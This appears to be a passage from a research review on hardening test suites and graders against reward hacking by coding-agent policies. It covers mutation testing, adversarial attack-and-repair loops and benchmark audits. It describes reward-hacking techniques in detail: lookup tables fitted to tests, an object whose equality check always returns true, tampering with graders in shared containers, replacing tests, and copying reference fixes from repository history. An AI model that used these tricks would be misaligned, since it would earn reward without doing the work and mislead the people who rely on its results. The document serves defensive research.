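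The training software then scales the credits to add up to one, so three of these assertions get a third each. When an attempt scores above the average for its task, the software reinforces the tokens in each assertion more strongly, in proportion to the assertion's share. It does this only if the patch is correct or the test killed everything in $S$.

### Kills that don't count

In Mohsin and colleagues' system, a variant counts as killed only if an assertion fails. If the test crashes with an uncaught error, it earns no credit. Without this rule, the policy could earn credit with a test that checks nothing:

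```python
def test_late_fee():
    late_fee(3)
```

This test would "kill" any variant that crashes, but it would accept one that charges a million for a book three days late. Worse, a test that tries to import a file that doesn't exist would crash on every variant and seem to kill them all. When Mohsin and colleagues gave credit for crashes, the policy's pass rate on the 270 held-out tasks fell from 43.0% to 39.6%, and its tests became less reliable. Denying credit for crashes has a drawback, since many real bugs cause them. To get credit for finding such a bug, a test has to catch the error and turn it into a failed assertion.

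For a similar reason, Huang and colleagues gave no reward for coverage, which a policy could raise with tests that check almost nothing.

The crash rule doesn't stop a test from failing on purpose. A test that runs the patched code and ends with `assert False` would kill all eight variants through a failed assertion. If the policy's patch is correct, this is a false rejection, but the penalty is only 0.25, so VERIF is still 1.25. A legitimate test that kills six variants gets 0.75. If the patch is wrong, the useless test gets the full 1.5, because the hidden tests also reject the patch. The formula alone does not prevent such a test from looking good, although Mohsin and colleagues write that the penalty does. Requiring the test to pass on a known correct patch before any kill counts would fix this.

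The policy doesn't seem to have learned this trick. After reinforcement learning, its tests accepted 80% of the correct patches in a fixed collection, up from 72% before. The policy may never have used the trick often enough for training to reinforce it.

### What the reward changed

Mohsin and colleagues trained several versions of the policy from the same starting point to see which parts of the reward mattered. The table shows how often each version's first patch passed the hidden tests on the 270 held-out tasks. It also shows verifier precision, the share of patches accepted by the policy's tests that also passed the hidden tests.

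| Training | Pass rate | Verifier precision |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 35.2% | 26.8% |
| Reward for correct patches only | 39.6% | 28.5% |
| Plus VERIF, without credit for individual assertions | 40.7% | 38.4% |
| Full reward | 43.0% | 41.7% |
| Full reward without mutation evaluation | 38.1% | 29.5% |

Rewarding correct patches alone improved the patches but made the tests only slightly more precise. Most of the gain in precision came with VERIF. Without the mutants, the rest of the reward led to a slightly lower pass rate than rewarding correct patches alone.

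The differences in pass rate are small in absolute terms. The model trained with the full reward solved about nine more tasks than the one rewarded only for correct patches, and some of that gap could be chance. The change in precision is larger and easier to attribute to the mutants. Part of it may come simply from learning to write assertions, though, since the median test contained none before reinforcement learning and 11 afterwards.

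A precision of 41.7% means most of the patches the tests accepted were still wrong, partly because wrong patches were far more common than correct ones. On the fixed collection, the trained policy's tests accepted 80% of correct patches and 12.6% of wrong ones, which would give a precision of about 41% if one patch in ten was correct. Gupta and Joshi's measure, $J$, rose from 0.45 before reinforcement learning to 0.67 after, although the tests were worse at rejecting errors unlike those in training.

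Better tests also helped the policy choose among its own patches. When it made eight attempts at each task and used its tests to pick one, the chosen patch was correct on 50.5% of tasks, up from 38.5% before reinforcement learning. Some of this gain came from better patches, since at least one of the eight was correct on 60.7% of tasks, up from 51.1%. But in a separate experiment, the original model's pass rate rose from 31.9% to 36.5% when only its tests were replaced with the trained policy's.

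The source of the variants also mattered. With rule-based variants alone, the pass rate was 40.4% and the precision 35.0%. The policy learned to kill every variant on all its training tasks, but its tests caught only 66% of a fresh set of mutants. When Claude Opus 4.8 wrote some of the variants, the policy killed every variant on 88% of training tasks, and its tests caught 85% of fresh mutants. Easy mutants can therefore make training look more successful than it is.

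The main version of the reward credits individual assertions for killing wrong programs but doesn't penalise them individually for rejecting correct ones. If one assertion in a good test requires an exact error message, the penalty for false rejection applies to the whole attempt and doesn't identify the assertion at fault. Mohsin and colleagues tried a version that also penalised individual assertions for rejecting correct alternative patches. Acceptance of those patches rose from 78% to 84%, which still left about one in six rejected. The rejection of wrong patches stayed almost the same, at 88.0% compared with 87.4%.

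## Whether generated mutants resemble the errors of trained policies

A test that kills a mutant improves a reward only if it also catches wrong programs that the policy writes. That depends on whether mutants resemble those programs, and resemblance can mean at least three things:

- The mutant's text is similar to the error's.
- The mutant fails the same tests as the error. Researchers call this coupling.
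- A test written to kill the mutant also catches the error.

A reward needs the last of these, and similar text doesn't guarantee it. The lookup table that passed all four tests of `late_fee` looks nothing like the `days <= 1` mutant, yet the test that kills the mutant also catches the table. If a policy changed the function's condition to `days in (0, -2)`, the result would closely resemble the `days == 0` mutant, but the test that kills that mutant checks only −2, so the policy's version would pass.

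The coupling effect, the assumption that tests for small faults also catch larger ones, is also a claim about whether mutants are useful. Most studies of mutant realism have instead measured whether mutants and real faults fail the same tests, which is easier to compute.

### Comparison with human bugs

Wang, Chen and colleagues compared mutants with 851 real Java bugs. Each bug came with its fix and at least one test that reveals it. They generated mutants of the fixed code around each bug and counted a mutant as coupled to the bug if it failed at least one of the revealing tests. They counted a bug as detected if it had at least one coupled mutant.

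They also measured how closely the two sets of failing tests matched, using the Ochiai coefficient:

$$\text{Ochiai}(m, b) = \frac{|F_m \cap F_b|}{\sqrt{|F_m| \times |F_b|}}$$

Here $F_m$ is the set of tests that the mutant fails and $F_b$ is the set of tests that the bug fails. The coefficient is 1 if the sets are identical and 0 if they share no tests.

Suppose a programmer wrote `late_fee` as `return 2 * days`, forgetting both the limit and the rule about early returns. This bug fails the 20-day test and the −2 test. The `days == 0` mutant fails only the −2 test, so its coefficient is $1/\sqrt{1 \times 2} \approx 0.71$. The `2 + days` mutant fails the 3-day and 20-day tests and gets 0.5, even though adding instead of multiplying is quite a different mistake. With so few tests, the coefficient is a crude measure of similarity. *Vulnerability Mimicking Mutants* (2023), which applies it to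 security flaws, counts a mutant as mimicking a flaw only if the coefficient is exactly 1.

The table shows results for two rule-based tools, the LLMorpheus prompt, and the prompt that Wang, Chen and colleagues wrote themselves.

| Method | Mutants | Bugs detected | Mutants coupled | Average Ochiai |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIT (rules) | 340,728 | 40.1% | 23.5% | 0.23 |
| Major (rules) | 20,831 | 66.9% | 38.9% | 0.36 |
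| LLMorpheus, GPT-4o | 20,043 | 68.5% | 51.7% | 0.24 |
| New prompt, GPT-4o | 31,945 | 89.9% | 50.6% | 0.56 |
| New prompt, DeepSeek-V3 | 33,596 | 91.1% | 50.8% | 0.60 |

The paper gives average detection rates of 76.5% for language models and 41.6% for rule-based tools (44.2% in the abstract). The 41.6% is mostly PIT's result, because the average is weighted by the number of mutants and PIT made 94% of the rule-based ones. Major is a stronger baseline, and GPT-4o with the new prompt beat it by 23 percentage points.

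Memorisation doesn't seem to explain this lead. Most of the bugs are old and public, but 246 come from programming contests held after GPT-4o's training data ended. GPT-4o's mutants detected 85% of these and Major's detected 56%.

However, the resemblance is loose. Only 6.8% of GPT-4o's mutants failed all the tests that reveal the bug and no others, compared with 9.6% of Major's. Another 32.5% failed some of the revealing tests along with unrelated ones. Some overlap is also expected because the mutants were in the same code as the bug.

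In a follow-up with 1,991 bugs, Wang, Deng and colleagues compared the earlier prompt with SMART, their system that shows the model similar bug fixes. SMART raised the detection rate from 57.9% to 92.6% and the average Ochiai coefficient from 0.26 to 0.38. The share of coupled mutants barely changed, from 53.1% to 54.9%.

This suggests that SMART mainly helped by producing usable mutants for more of the bugs, since a bug with no mutants can't be detected, however realistic the mutants for other bugs are. On one of the two bug collections, GPT-4o with the earlier prompt returned only 6,519 of the 46,873 mutants requested and detected 29.9% of the bugs.

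Wang, Deng and colleagues also found that between 1.9% and 2.6% of mutants exactly matched the text of the real bug in one collection, and fewer than 0.3% did in the other. Mutants can therefore fail the same tests as a bug without reproducing its text.

However, the people who wrote these bugs were trying to write working software, whereas a trained policy is rewarded for passing a fixed set of tests. Every bug in these collections also fails at least one test, but a false acceptance passes them all, so its Ochiai coefficient is undefined until someone writes a test that catches it.

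### What kinds of errors models make

The closest evidence comes from wrong patches written by coding agents. In *SWE-ABS*, two of the researchers classified the causes of the errors in 100 patches that had passed the original tests but failed the new ones.

| Cause | Patches |
|---|---|
| Faulty logic | 47 |
| Incomplete fix | 35 |
| Wrong type | 7 |
| Wrong boundary | 6 |
| Off by one | 1 |
| Other | 4 |

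Rule-based tools introduce many boundary and off-by-one errors, but those two categories account for only 7% of this sample. However, the categories group errors by cause, not by the size of the edit that would reproduce them, so a single wrong operator can count as a logic error. The sample also leaves out any errors that the SWE-ABS tests miss.

The researchers suggest that training on test results encourages these shallow fixes. That is plausible, but the classification can't show it, because they did not compare agents trained in different ways.

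Mohsin and colleagues tested more directly whether practice with mutants helps a model catch other errors. They had their model write tests at three stages of training, then ran the tests on wrong patches from four sources. The table shows the share of these patches that the tests rejected.

| Source of wrong patches | Original model | After imitation training | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
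| Kinds of rule used in training | 72% | 80% | 91% |
| Kinds of rule kept out of training | 64% | 73% | 84% |
| A mutant-writing model not used in training | 58% | 68% | 79% |
| Mistakes by other models attempting the repair | 51% | 62% | 74% |

The natural mistakes seem to be harder to catch in general, so the fall from 91% to 74% may not be due to training on mutants instead of natural mistakes. The original model, which had no such training, shows a similar fall, from 72% to 51%.

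Reinforcement learning raised the rejection rate by 11 or 12 points for every source, so most of what the model learned transferred. The transfer looks weaker when measured by the relative drop in missed errors. The share missed fell by 55% for familiar mutants, from 20% to 9%, but by only 32% for natural mistakes, from 38% to 26%.

The natural mistakes in this experiment were patches that failed the benchmark's own tests. The results therefore don't show how well the model would catch mistakes that pass those tests, which are the ones a hardened test suite needs to catch.

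### Wrong fixes that passed their tests

Rajan looked for such mistakes in the SWE-smith training data, which contains only attempts that passed their tests. Rajan selected one patch per task from 12 repositories, taking only patches that differed from the reference patch. For each task, a model wrote a script that ran the submitted patch and the reference patch on the same inputs.

Of the 873 patches with a clear result, 530 behaved differently from the reference on some input, and 169 did so on an input that the issue describes. A model reviewer judged 60 of those 169 (6.9% of the 873) to be wrong fixes. It judged 91 harmless, often because they differed only in ordering or formatting, and 18 unclear.

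A second model agreed on 56 of the 60 and marked 32 others as wrong, so the rate is 6.4% if both reviewers must agree and 10.5% if either is enough. No person checked the labels.

Some of these patches are partial fixes or break something else. One removed a login service's checks for a secure connection and a valid signature. Others were fitted to the tests, including the patches described earlier that detected a tested path or the tests' random seeds. Rajan doesn't report how many of the 60 are of each kind.

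The same method found 26 wrong fixes among 485 patches from R2E-Gym, another training set. One patch set a cookie on every subdomain of a website even when the user had turned that option off. In a third set, Open-SWE-Traces, stricter reviews found nine wrong fixes among 384 patches. Seven were partial fixes or broke something else. The other two passed because the tests checked only unrelated changes the developers had made at the same time, so a patch could receive full reward without fixing the issue.

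The SWE-smith patches passed a filter, but they did not come from a policy trained by reinforcement learning on those tests. The filter accepted a wrong patch when an agent happened to write one, whereas reinforcement learning would also have made similar patches more likely in later attempts. The proportions of honest mistakes and test-fitted code could therefore change during training.

### Which errors a small edit can imitate

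Policy errors fall into three broad groups: honest mistakes, code fitted to the tests, and interference with grading.

Small edits can imitate many honest mistakes. For example, removing `str` from the reference patch in the Django password task reproduces an omission found in 25 agent patches. Models tend to make small edits when generating mutants, even when they are free to do more. In the study by Wang, Chen and colleagues, 89% of GPT-4o's mutants differed from the original by only one or two operations on the code's syntax tree.

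Removing part of the reference patch should be an especially easy way to imitate an incomplete fix. But language models seldom do this by themselves. Only 2.1% of GPT-4o's mutants in that study were deletions, compared with 15.3% of Major's. A developer could create these mutants mechanically by undoing one part of the reference patch at a time. Undoing the whole fix but keeping any unrelated changes would also expose the two faulty tasks in Open-SWE-Traces.

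It is harder to imitate a program that someone wrote from scratch after misunderstanding the task. *Intent-Based Mutation Testing* (2026) proposes changing the statement of what the program should do, then producing a new implementation from the altered statement. For the library, "up to a limit of 30" might become "for up to 30 days", which leads to this version:

```python
def late_fee(days):
    if days <= 0:
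        return 0
    return 2 * min(days, 30)
```

This is a natural misreading, and here the result is still close to the original. In a larger program, a misreading could affect many lines.

Code fitted to the tests can differ from a correct program by only one `if` statement that special-cases a tested path, or it can replace the whole function with a lookup table. The main prompt from Kiele and colleagues has rules against rewrites and "magic numbers", which make sense for generating subtle, realistic bugs but exclude many of the programs that a policy could use to exploit a reward. Tests written for ordinary mutants may still catch such a program if they include inputs that it doesn't handle.

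Interference with grading is different because the program affects how the tests reach their verdict. In Python, for example, a program can define an object that claims to be equal to everything:

```python
class Anything:
    def __eq__(self, other):
        return True

def late_fee(days):
    return Anything()
```

This function passes every test of the form `late_fee(x) == y`, so adding a hundred more, each written to kill a different mutant, would not catch it. A test that checks whether the result is a number would, but a test writer wouldn't need one to kill an ordinary mutant of the fee calculation. The SWE-ABS pipeline would probably discard a mutant like this because it keeps only those relevant to the issue. Developers need to protect the grading process separately, for example by running the submitted program in one process and comparing its answers in another.

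### From mutant survival to false acceptance

Even if a hardened suite kills nearly all of a generator's mutants, a developer can't draw a conclusion about the policy without knowing how much more often the policy writes a given wrong program than the generator does.

Let $q(x)$ be the share of the generator's non-equivalent mutants that are program $x$, and let $\pi(x)$ be the share of the policy's attempts that are $x$. Let $A$ be the set of wrong programs that the suite accepts. If $\pi(x) \le c\,q(x)$ for every program in $A$, then

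$$\sum_{x \in A} \pi(x) \;\le\; c \sum_{x \in A} q(x) \;=\; c\,s$$

The left side is the share of the policy's attempts that are false acceptances, and $s$ is the share of mutants that survive. If 1% of mutants survive and the policy writes each accepted wrong program at most five times as often as the generator does, then at most 5% of the policy's attempts are false acceptances.

If the tests check only behaviour, all programs that behave alike get the same verdict, so $x$ can stand for all of them. The argument therefore requires the generator to cover the policy's wrong behaviours, but the mutants' code doesn't need to match the policy's.

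However, $c$ may be enormous. If the policy can write an accepted program that the generator never writes, such as a lookup table that the prompt rules out, no finite $c$ is sufficient.

Training can increase $c$ even when the generator covers everything at first. Suppose one accepted wrong program makes up 0.1% of the mutants and 0.1% of the policy's attempts. For that program, $c = 1$ is enough. If training reinforces it until it makes up half of all attempts, $c$ must be at least 500. With a survival rate of 1%, the bound is then at least 500%, which is too loose to be useful.

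Training increases $c$ where it does the most damage, because only accepted programs earn a reward. Some training methods limit this by penalising the policy for moving away from its starting point, but Mohsin and colleagues used no such penalty. Some experiments suggest that training mostly selects errors the base model already makes. If so, its mistakes would at least show which programs to watch.

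The developer could also use the current policy as the generator. Then $c = 1$ by definition, at least until the next update. But while a mutant's fault is known, someone has to work out which of the policy's programs are wrong, for example with Rajan's method. Writing the test scripts for the SWE-smith patches cost about $46 in model fees, although the two reviewers often disagreed about which differences mattered.

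The inequality gives only an upper limit, so a high survival rate does not show that a policy will exploit the suite. Rajan also applied mutation to tasks from Terminal-Bench-Science, where models produce scientific results instead of patches. Rajan corrupted the reference results using simple rules, such as rescaling them or adding noise. On 5 of 40 tasks, the graders accepted clearly wrong results. An agent told to attack the graders completed attempts on four of those five tasks, and all four attempts failed. A policy might also never find some of the gaps that mutants reveal, although a stronger attacker could do better than this agent.

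### How much a clean result proves

The survival rate also has to be estimated from a sample. If a suite misses a share $\rho$ of the generator's non-equivalent mutants, the probability that it kills $M$ independently drawn ones is $(1 - \rho)^M$. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for $\rho$ gives the 95% upper limit that Mohsin and colleagues use when every mutant in the sample dies:

$$\rho = 1 - 0.05^{1/M}$$

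| Fresh mutants, all killed | Upper limit on survival |
|---|---|
| 8 | 31% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

A test suite that misses 31% of mutants would still kill all eight mutants in a sample of eight about one time in 20. Even with 59 mutants, a policy with $c = 5$ could have a false acceptance rate of up to 25%.

The formula applies only if the suite was finished before anyone sampled the mutants. Suppose a developer finds eight surviving mutants and writes a test to kill each one. The new suite kills all eight by construction, whether it would miss 1% or 60% of other mutants, so those eight kills provide no evidence about the survival rate.

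Success on the training variants can be misleading. Mohsin and colleagues trained a model only on rule-based variants, and its tests killed every variant in training but only 66% of fresh mutants. Beside that result, the paper's table lists an upper limit of 4.6%, based on 64 mutants. That limit holds only for a test that killed all 64, and these tests missed about a third on average.

A developer needs to finalize the test suite before drawing new mutants to check it. If a mutant survives and the developer adds a test for it, checking the revised suite requires another new sample. The draws also need to be independent, so it is safer to request each mutant separately, because a model that writes ten in one response may make each one differ from the others. The developer also needs to be careful when discarding surviving mutants as equivalent to the original program, since one mistake can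 make a failed check appear to pass.

Checking each of the 2,115 tasks in *SPROUT*'s standard run with 59 mutants would take 124,785 mutants. One sample drawn across all the tasks would need far fewer, but it would bound only the average survival rate. A few tasks could still have very weak tests, and the policy could learn to exploit them.

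## How hardened tests hold up against attackers

A mutation score measures how well a test suite rejects a given set of wrong programs. An attacker isn't limited to that set and can keep trying other programs until one passes, so a suite with a high mutation score can still be easy to exploit.

### Strength depends on the attacker

The reward strength of a test suite is how rarely an attacker obtains reward for wrong work. It varies with which model is attacking, what that model can see and how many attempts it gets.

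The four tests of `late_fee` have a perfect mutation score, but they don't stop an attacker that can read them, because it can write the lookup table straight away. An attacker that knows only the library's rule, and learns only whether each attempt passed, would have to guess which values the tests use.

The number of attempts matters even when each one is unlikely to work. If every attempt succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts is

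$$1 - (1 - p)^k$$

With $p$ at 5%, eight attempts give a 34% chance and a hundred give more than 99%.

Rajan measured how much the attacker matters on 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, using the benchmark's original tests. The attacker received the issue, the tests a fix must pass, and the first 30 lines of the reference patch, which the prompt described as the fix to avoid. It could propose up to three patches per task. Rajan calls a task hackable if one of these patches passes the tests but behaves differently from the reference patch on some input.

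| Attacker | Reference patch | Hackable tasks | Hackable on an input the issue describes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Partly shown | 22.4% | 8.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Partly shown | 57.8% | 21.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Withheld | 32.0% | 10.2% |

Every row uses the same tests. The figures for Sonnet 5.5 are averages over three runs. When the attacker saw part of the reference patch, it hacked 28 or 29 tasks in each run and 35 different tasks (71%) across all three, so even tripling a small budget exposed several more hackable tasks.

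The last row is the closest to the situation of a policy in training, because the policy doesn't see the reference patch either. The match is still poor, because this attacker could read the tests, which developers usually hide from a policy, but had far fewer attempts than a policy gets.

### A passing attack may be a correct fix

A model told to cheat sometimes fixes the bug instead. Nearly a third of the attacker's passing patches matched the reference when Rajan left it out of the prompt, compared with only 4% when the prompt included part of it.

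Counting every pass as a successful attack would make the tests look weaker than they are. Sonnet 4's patches passed the tests on 14 tasks (28.6%), but on three of those tasks the only passing patches were the reference fix itself. Excluding those three tasks gives the 22.4% in the table.

Rajan set aside the patches whose text matched the reference, then ran the rest and the reference on the same 6 to 12 inputs, as with the SWE-smith patches. This comparison can miss differences, and a difference isn't always an error, because the issue may allow more than one behaviour. The last column of the table is stricter for that reason. Rajan also read Sonnet 4's passing patches and judged that eight tasks (16.3%) had a genuine hack, but nobody read the 179 differing patches from Sonnet 5.5. The ranking of the attackers is therefore more reliable than any single percentage.

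### A benchmark after 404 hours of repair

Tests can remain weak after careful human repair, because the people repairing them may be looking for other problems. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) describes an overhaul of SWE-bench Pro. Twenty-three engineers spent 404 hours on the project, which repaired or removed 480 of the 731 tasks and left 642.

Most of the repairs dealt with false rejection or faults in the grading software. In 119 tasks, the tests required something that the instructions didn't mention, and the engineers usually added it to the instructions. They discarded 33 tasks whose tests were too weak and kept one, adding a single assertion to its tests. One of the project's two final audits examined only failed attempts, so it could not have found a wrong patch that passed.

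Rajan then had Sonnet 5.5 attack 100 of the remaining tasks, once with the information an ordinary agent would have and once after reading the tests. An attack counted only if Rajan could produce an extra test that the reference patch passed and the attack failed. Sonnet 5.5 succeeded on 23 tasks, in some cases by storing answers for the tested inputs. On another 35 tasks, a patch passed the tests but the checks couldn't settle whether it was correct, so 23% is a minimum for this attacker. The 23% isn't comparable with the 57.8% on SWE-bench Verified, where any difference in behaviour was enough.

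The 23 extra tests close the gaps that the attacker found. A second round of attacks might find others.

The same kind of attack succeeded much less often on Terminal-Bench 4.1, a set of tasks that agents carry out by typing commands. Sonnet 5.5 broke 2 of the 62 tasks, in both cases only after reading the grader, the program that awards the reward.

### What mutation finds and attacks miss

A grader can be loose even when attacks on it fail. Rajan tested 40 graders on Terminal-Bench-Science with 780 corrupted results and found five that were loose. Sonnet 5.5 had broken none of the five in its single attempts. The attacking agent had an hour per task and instructions to try at least three kinds of attack, but it also failed on the four that it finished.

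Four of the five loose graders accepted numbers further from the right answer than the task allowed. One accepted a map of a physical property with every value multiplied by 1.34. The fifth checked only the number of rows and the smallest value in each table, so the other entries could be meaningless.

Mutation finds such gaps easily because it introduces errors into a correct answer, which an attacker usually doesn't have. To submit a map that is wrong by exactly a factor of 1.34, an attacker would first have to solve most of the task, and an agent that could do that would have little reason to cheat. However, a policy that is honestly attempting the task might make an error of this size and still receive full reward.

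Attacks find gaps that simple corruption misses because an attacker can use anything it can reach, including predictable test data and the software around the grader. On Terminal-Bench-Science, Sonnet 5.5 broke one task outside the five by reproducing data that the grader generated the same way every time. Scaling or shuffling the reference results would not produce that attack. A successful attack also shows that some model can get the reward, whereas a surviving mutant shows only that the grader would reward a certain mistake if a model made it.

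*Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers* (Abrich, 2026) used mutation to find another kind of error that attacks tend to miss. AppWorld is a benchmark in which agents use simulated everyday apps. In one task, the agent must request money from colleagues who haven't paid for a dinner. Abrich repeated the last request in a correct run, and the grader still gave full marks, although one colleague had received two requests.

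An audit that looks for undeserved increases in score can't detect duplicate requests, because a run with duplicates gets the same score as a correct run. Adding one assertion that counts the requests fixed this. A similar assertion worked for a task of adding songs to a queue. Across three variants of each task, the new assertions rejected all six runs with duplicates and accepted all six correct runs.

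### Alternating attack and repair

Attacks can also guide repairs, much as surviving mutants do. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (Zeng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) alternates between attacks and repairs. It first isolates the grader in a separate container (a self-contained copy of an operating system and its files) and copies in only a specified list of the agent's output files. When the agent and grader share a container, as they often do, the agent can alter programs or files that the grader will later use.

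The loop then has three steps:

1. An attacker model reads the grader and tries to earn full reward without doing the task.
2. If it succeeds, a second model repairs the grader or shortens the list of files that the grader receives.
3. The system keeps the repair only if a reviewing model approves it, known honest solutions still pass, and a model that hasn't seen the grader can still solve the task.

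The next attack targets the repaired version, and the cycle repeats for up to 15 rounds. GPT-5.6-Luna, a relatively weak model, did this work on 102 Terminal-Bench tasks. Zeng and colleagues then tested the results with stronger models, including Claude Opus 5, which made three attempts per task under each condition. An attempt counted as a success only if it received full reward and another model judged that it had cheated.

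| Opus 5's successful attempts | Original | Grader isolated | Isolated and repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack without hints | 69.9% | 30.1% | 12.1% |
| Attack with known exploits described | 95.4% | 18.3% | 5.2% |
| Attack after reading the grader | 99.3% | 96.1% | 63.1% |
| Honest attempt | 93.1% | 94.4% | 91.2% |

Against an attacker that hadn't read the grader, isolation lowered the success rate without hints by 39.8 points, and repair lowered it by another 18. Isolation also stopped most of the known exploits, because they worked mostly by interfering with the software that runs the tests.

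Isolation alone gained only 3.2 points against an attacker that had read the grader, because such an attacker can prepare output that satisfies the checks without tampering with the grader. Repair then lowered the attacker's success rate by 33 points.

However, repair needed isolation to work, because a better check is of little use if the attacker can replace the software that runs it. When Zeng and colleagues ran the loop without isolating the grader, Opus 5 still succeeded in 92.8% of attempts after reading the grader. Each measure alone lowered this attacker's success rate by less than 7 percentage points, while the two together lowered it by 36.

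### One repair or many

Zeng and colleagues tried a simpler approach in which they collected up to 15 successful attacks on each isolated grader, then made a single repair to address them all. The success rates below are for Opus 5 after it had read the grader.

| Repair of the isolated graders | Attack success | Honest attempts that pass |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| One repair, with checks on honest solutions | 83.3% | 93.8% |
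| One repair, without those checks | 72.5% | 83.0% |
| Repeated repair, with checks | 63.1% | 91.2% |

Repeated repair did better because each fix changes what the next attack has to get past. In one task, the attacker first replaced the real tests with its own. After a repair stopped this, it found ways to disable the comparisons, and later to produce answers for only the tested cases. The attacks collected at the start would not have revealed how the repaired grader could fail.

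The repeated method cost about $153 in model fees and the single checked repair about $25, so part of the gain may come from doing more work. But just two rounds of the repeated method lowered the attackers' success rate to 76.8%, compared with 83.3% for the single repair. The rate was 72.9% after five rounds, 67.0% after ten and 63.1% after fifteen, so it was still falling slowly when the rounds ended.

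The remaining successes were concentrated in certain tasks. If every attempt had an independent 63.1% chance of success, three attempts would break about 95% of tasks, but Opus 5 broke only 71.6%. The loop therefore made some graders hard to beat and left others easy to beat. A developer could remove the tasks with easily beaten graders from training, although an attacker who fails in three attempts might still beat a grader if given a thousand.

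What the attacker could see during hardening also mattered. When GPT-5.6-Luna was the attacker and couldn't read the grader, hardening lowered Opus 5's success rate only to 91.2% when Opus 5 could read it. *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (Zhong, Segal and colleagues, 2026) tested an earlier version of the method on 77 Terminal-Bench tasks, where it reduced attacks by Gemini 3.1 Pro from 39% to 17% of attempts. That result may overstate the method's strength, because the paper tested the hardened graders only against attackers that couldn't read them. Those graders also accepted fewer honest attempts, 65% instead of 76%.

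A policy normally can't read the grader, but over many rounds of training it can learn something about the checks from the rewards its attempts receive. Its knowledge of the checks probably lies somewhere between that of the two attackers, so neither the 12.1% nor the 63.1% is a forecast for a trained policy.

### Tests held back from the same suite

Developers often hide some tests and are suspicious of a program that passes the visible tests but fails the hidden ones. In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2026) checked how well this detects reward hacking, or earning the reward by exploiting the grading instead of solving the task. They gave three commercial coding agents 154 hard programming-contest problems, with test files that the agents could read and edit. They hid 30% of each problem's tests, up to ten per problem.

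The hidden tests were only slightly better than asking a language model to judge the code. On the 145 problems with clear requirements, they flagged nine submissions. Two were reward hacks and three were heuristics, programs that work for many inputs but don't solve the general problem. The other four were honest attempts that were too slow or missed an unusual case. Three more heuristic solutions passed every test, including the hidden ones.

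The hidden tests came from the same suite as the visible ones, so they had many of the same gaps. If a contest's tests seldom include a large input whose answer isn't zero, a program that returns zero for all large inputs may pass both sets. Tests written to kill surviving mutants could catch more such programs because they cover behavior the suite leaves out, but Gabor and colleagues didn't try this.

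The hidden tests caught programs that had stored the visible answers, and no such program passed them on a problem with clear requirements. The model judges were more accurate overall, but the setting was easy, with short programs and only 12 confirmed cases of misconduct among 308 submissions.

### Where more tests help and where they don't

Additional tests can catch failures that change something a test can observe, such as wrong results on untested inputs, missing parts of a fix, and side effects like the duplicate payment request. Mutants are a good source of such tests, and attacks can supply others.

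Adding tests to a fixed list helps against code fitted to particular tests only until the attacker learns the new ones. Changing the inputs is a better defence. In a task about speeding up a calculation, Zeng and colleagues found that an attacker could compute one answer and reuse it, because the grader repeated the same input while timing the program. The fix was to supply a new input for every timed run.

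No additional test can catch an agent that copies the reference patch, because the patch is correct. The reward is still undeserved if the aim is to teach the model to find the fix. Before the overhaul of SWE-bench Pro blocked internet access, one leading model copied published solutions word for word in 351 tasks it passed. Dan and colleagues report that the model still passed only 237 of those tasks once they blocked GitHub, the site that hosts the code.

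Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026), in *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, examined passing runs on the original SWE-bench Pro and found that many agents had read the fix in the project's stored history. They confirmed cheating on 73% of the tasks they compared for Claude Fable 5, 11% for its successor, Fable 5.1, and none for GPT-6 Astra. Access to the history and the internet varied between runs, so the differences may not be due to the models alone. When they repaired tasks, they found that blocking the route an agent had used could leave the same information available by another route, so they ran new agents on each repaired task instead of only replaying the old attack.

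Tests need to run in isolation to keep agents from interfering with the grader. Dan and colleagues' current setup applies the agent's patch to a clean copy of the project and runs the tests there, so altered files outside the patch have no effect. Some agents that couldn't download a software library had made a fake one, and their work passed in the container they had used but failed in the clean one. A fake library inside the patch would still get through, so the team also inspects the patches.

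A test cannot detect whether some requirements were met. Zhong and colleagues give the example of a task to overwrite a file several times before deleting it, so that nobody can recover the contents. Inside the container, the result looks the same as an ordinary deletion. Grading that task properly would require an environment that gives the grader access to the underlying storage.

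## What hardened tests change when a policy is trained

Hardened tests reject more wrong patches and make most attacks harder, but developers also need to know whether training on them produces a better model. Few experiments have trained policies on both weak and strong test suites, and their results differ.

### A weak suite that did little harm

After auditing several training sets, Rajan called for a direct comparison of training on repaired and unrepaired tasks with the same computing budget. In July 2026, Chuyifei Zhang published a small experiment of this kind, *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, using short programming problems. Zhang preregistered the main measures and the criteria for judging them before seeing any results.

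Zhang used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B, a small coding model, on 250 MBPP problems. In half of the runs, the reward came from the original tests, about three per problem. In the other half, it came from the extra tests that EvalPlus provides for the same problems in MBPP+, about 105 per problem. The two setups were otherwise the same, and each had five runs of 400 training steps with different random seeds.

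EvalPlus makes these extra tests by having a language model write some inputs, altering those automatically to make more, and taking the expected answers from a correct solution. This isn't mutation testing, because it alters the inputs rather than the program and no test has to kill a mutant. The experiment therefore shows the effect of a much larger test suite, however the tests are made. The extra tests replaced the original ones, but only 1.4% of the rewarded programs would have failed the originals.

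Zhang then tested the trained models on 292 other problems from MBPP and HumanEval, using extra tests to score all the models. Those trained on extra tests scored only 0.20 percentage points higher. The 95% upper limit on this gap was 0.75 points, within the 1.5 points below which Zhang had decided in advance to count a gap as small. If anything, the scoring favoured these models, because they had trained on tests of the same kind.

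The original, weaker tests inflated the reward. Average reward during training was 8.37 points higher with them than with the hardened tests, so a developer who watched only that number would have thought the weaker tests were working better.

The small gap is less reassuring because training improved the models only slightly. Their scores rose by 2.3 to 2.9 points on MBPP and by 1.6 to 1.7 points on HumanEval, or about 2 points overall. A gap of 0.75 points would be more than a third of that improvement. Because the improvement was so small, weak tests could have caused a large loss only by making the models worse than they were before training.

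### Where the undeserved reward went

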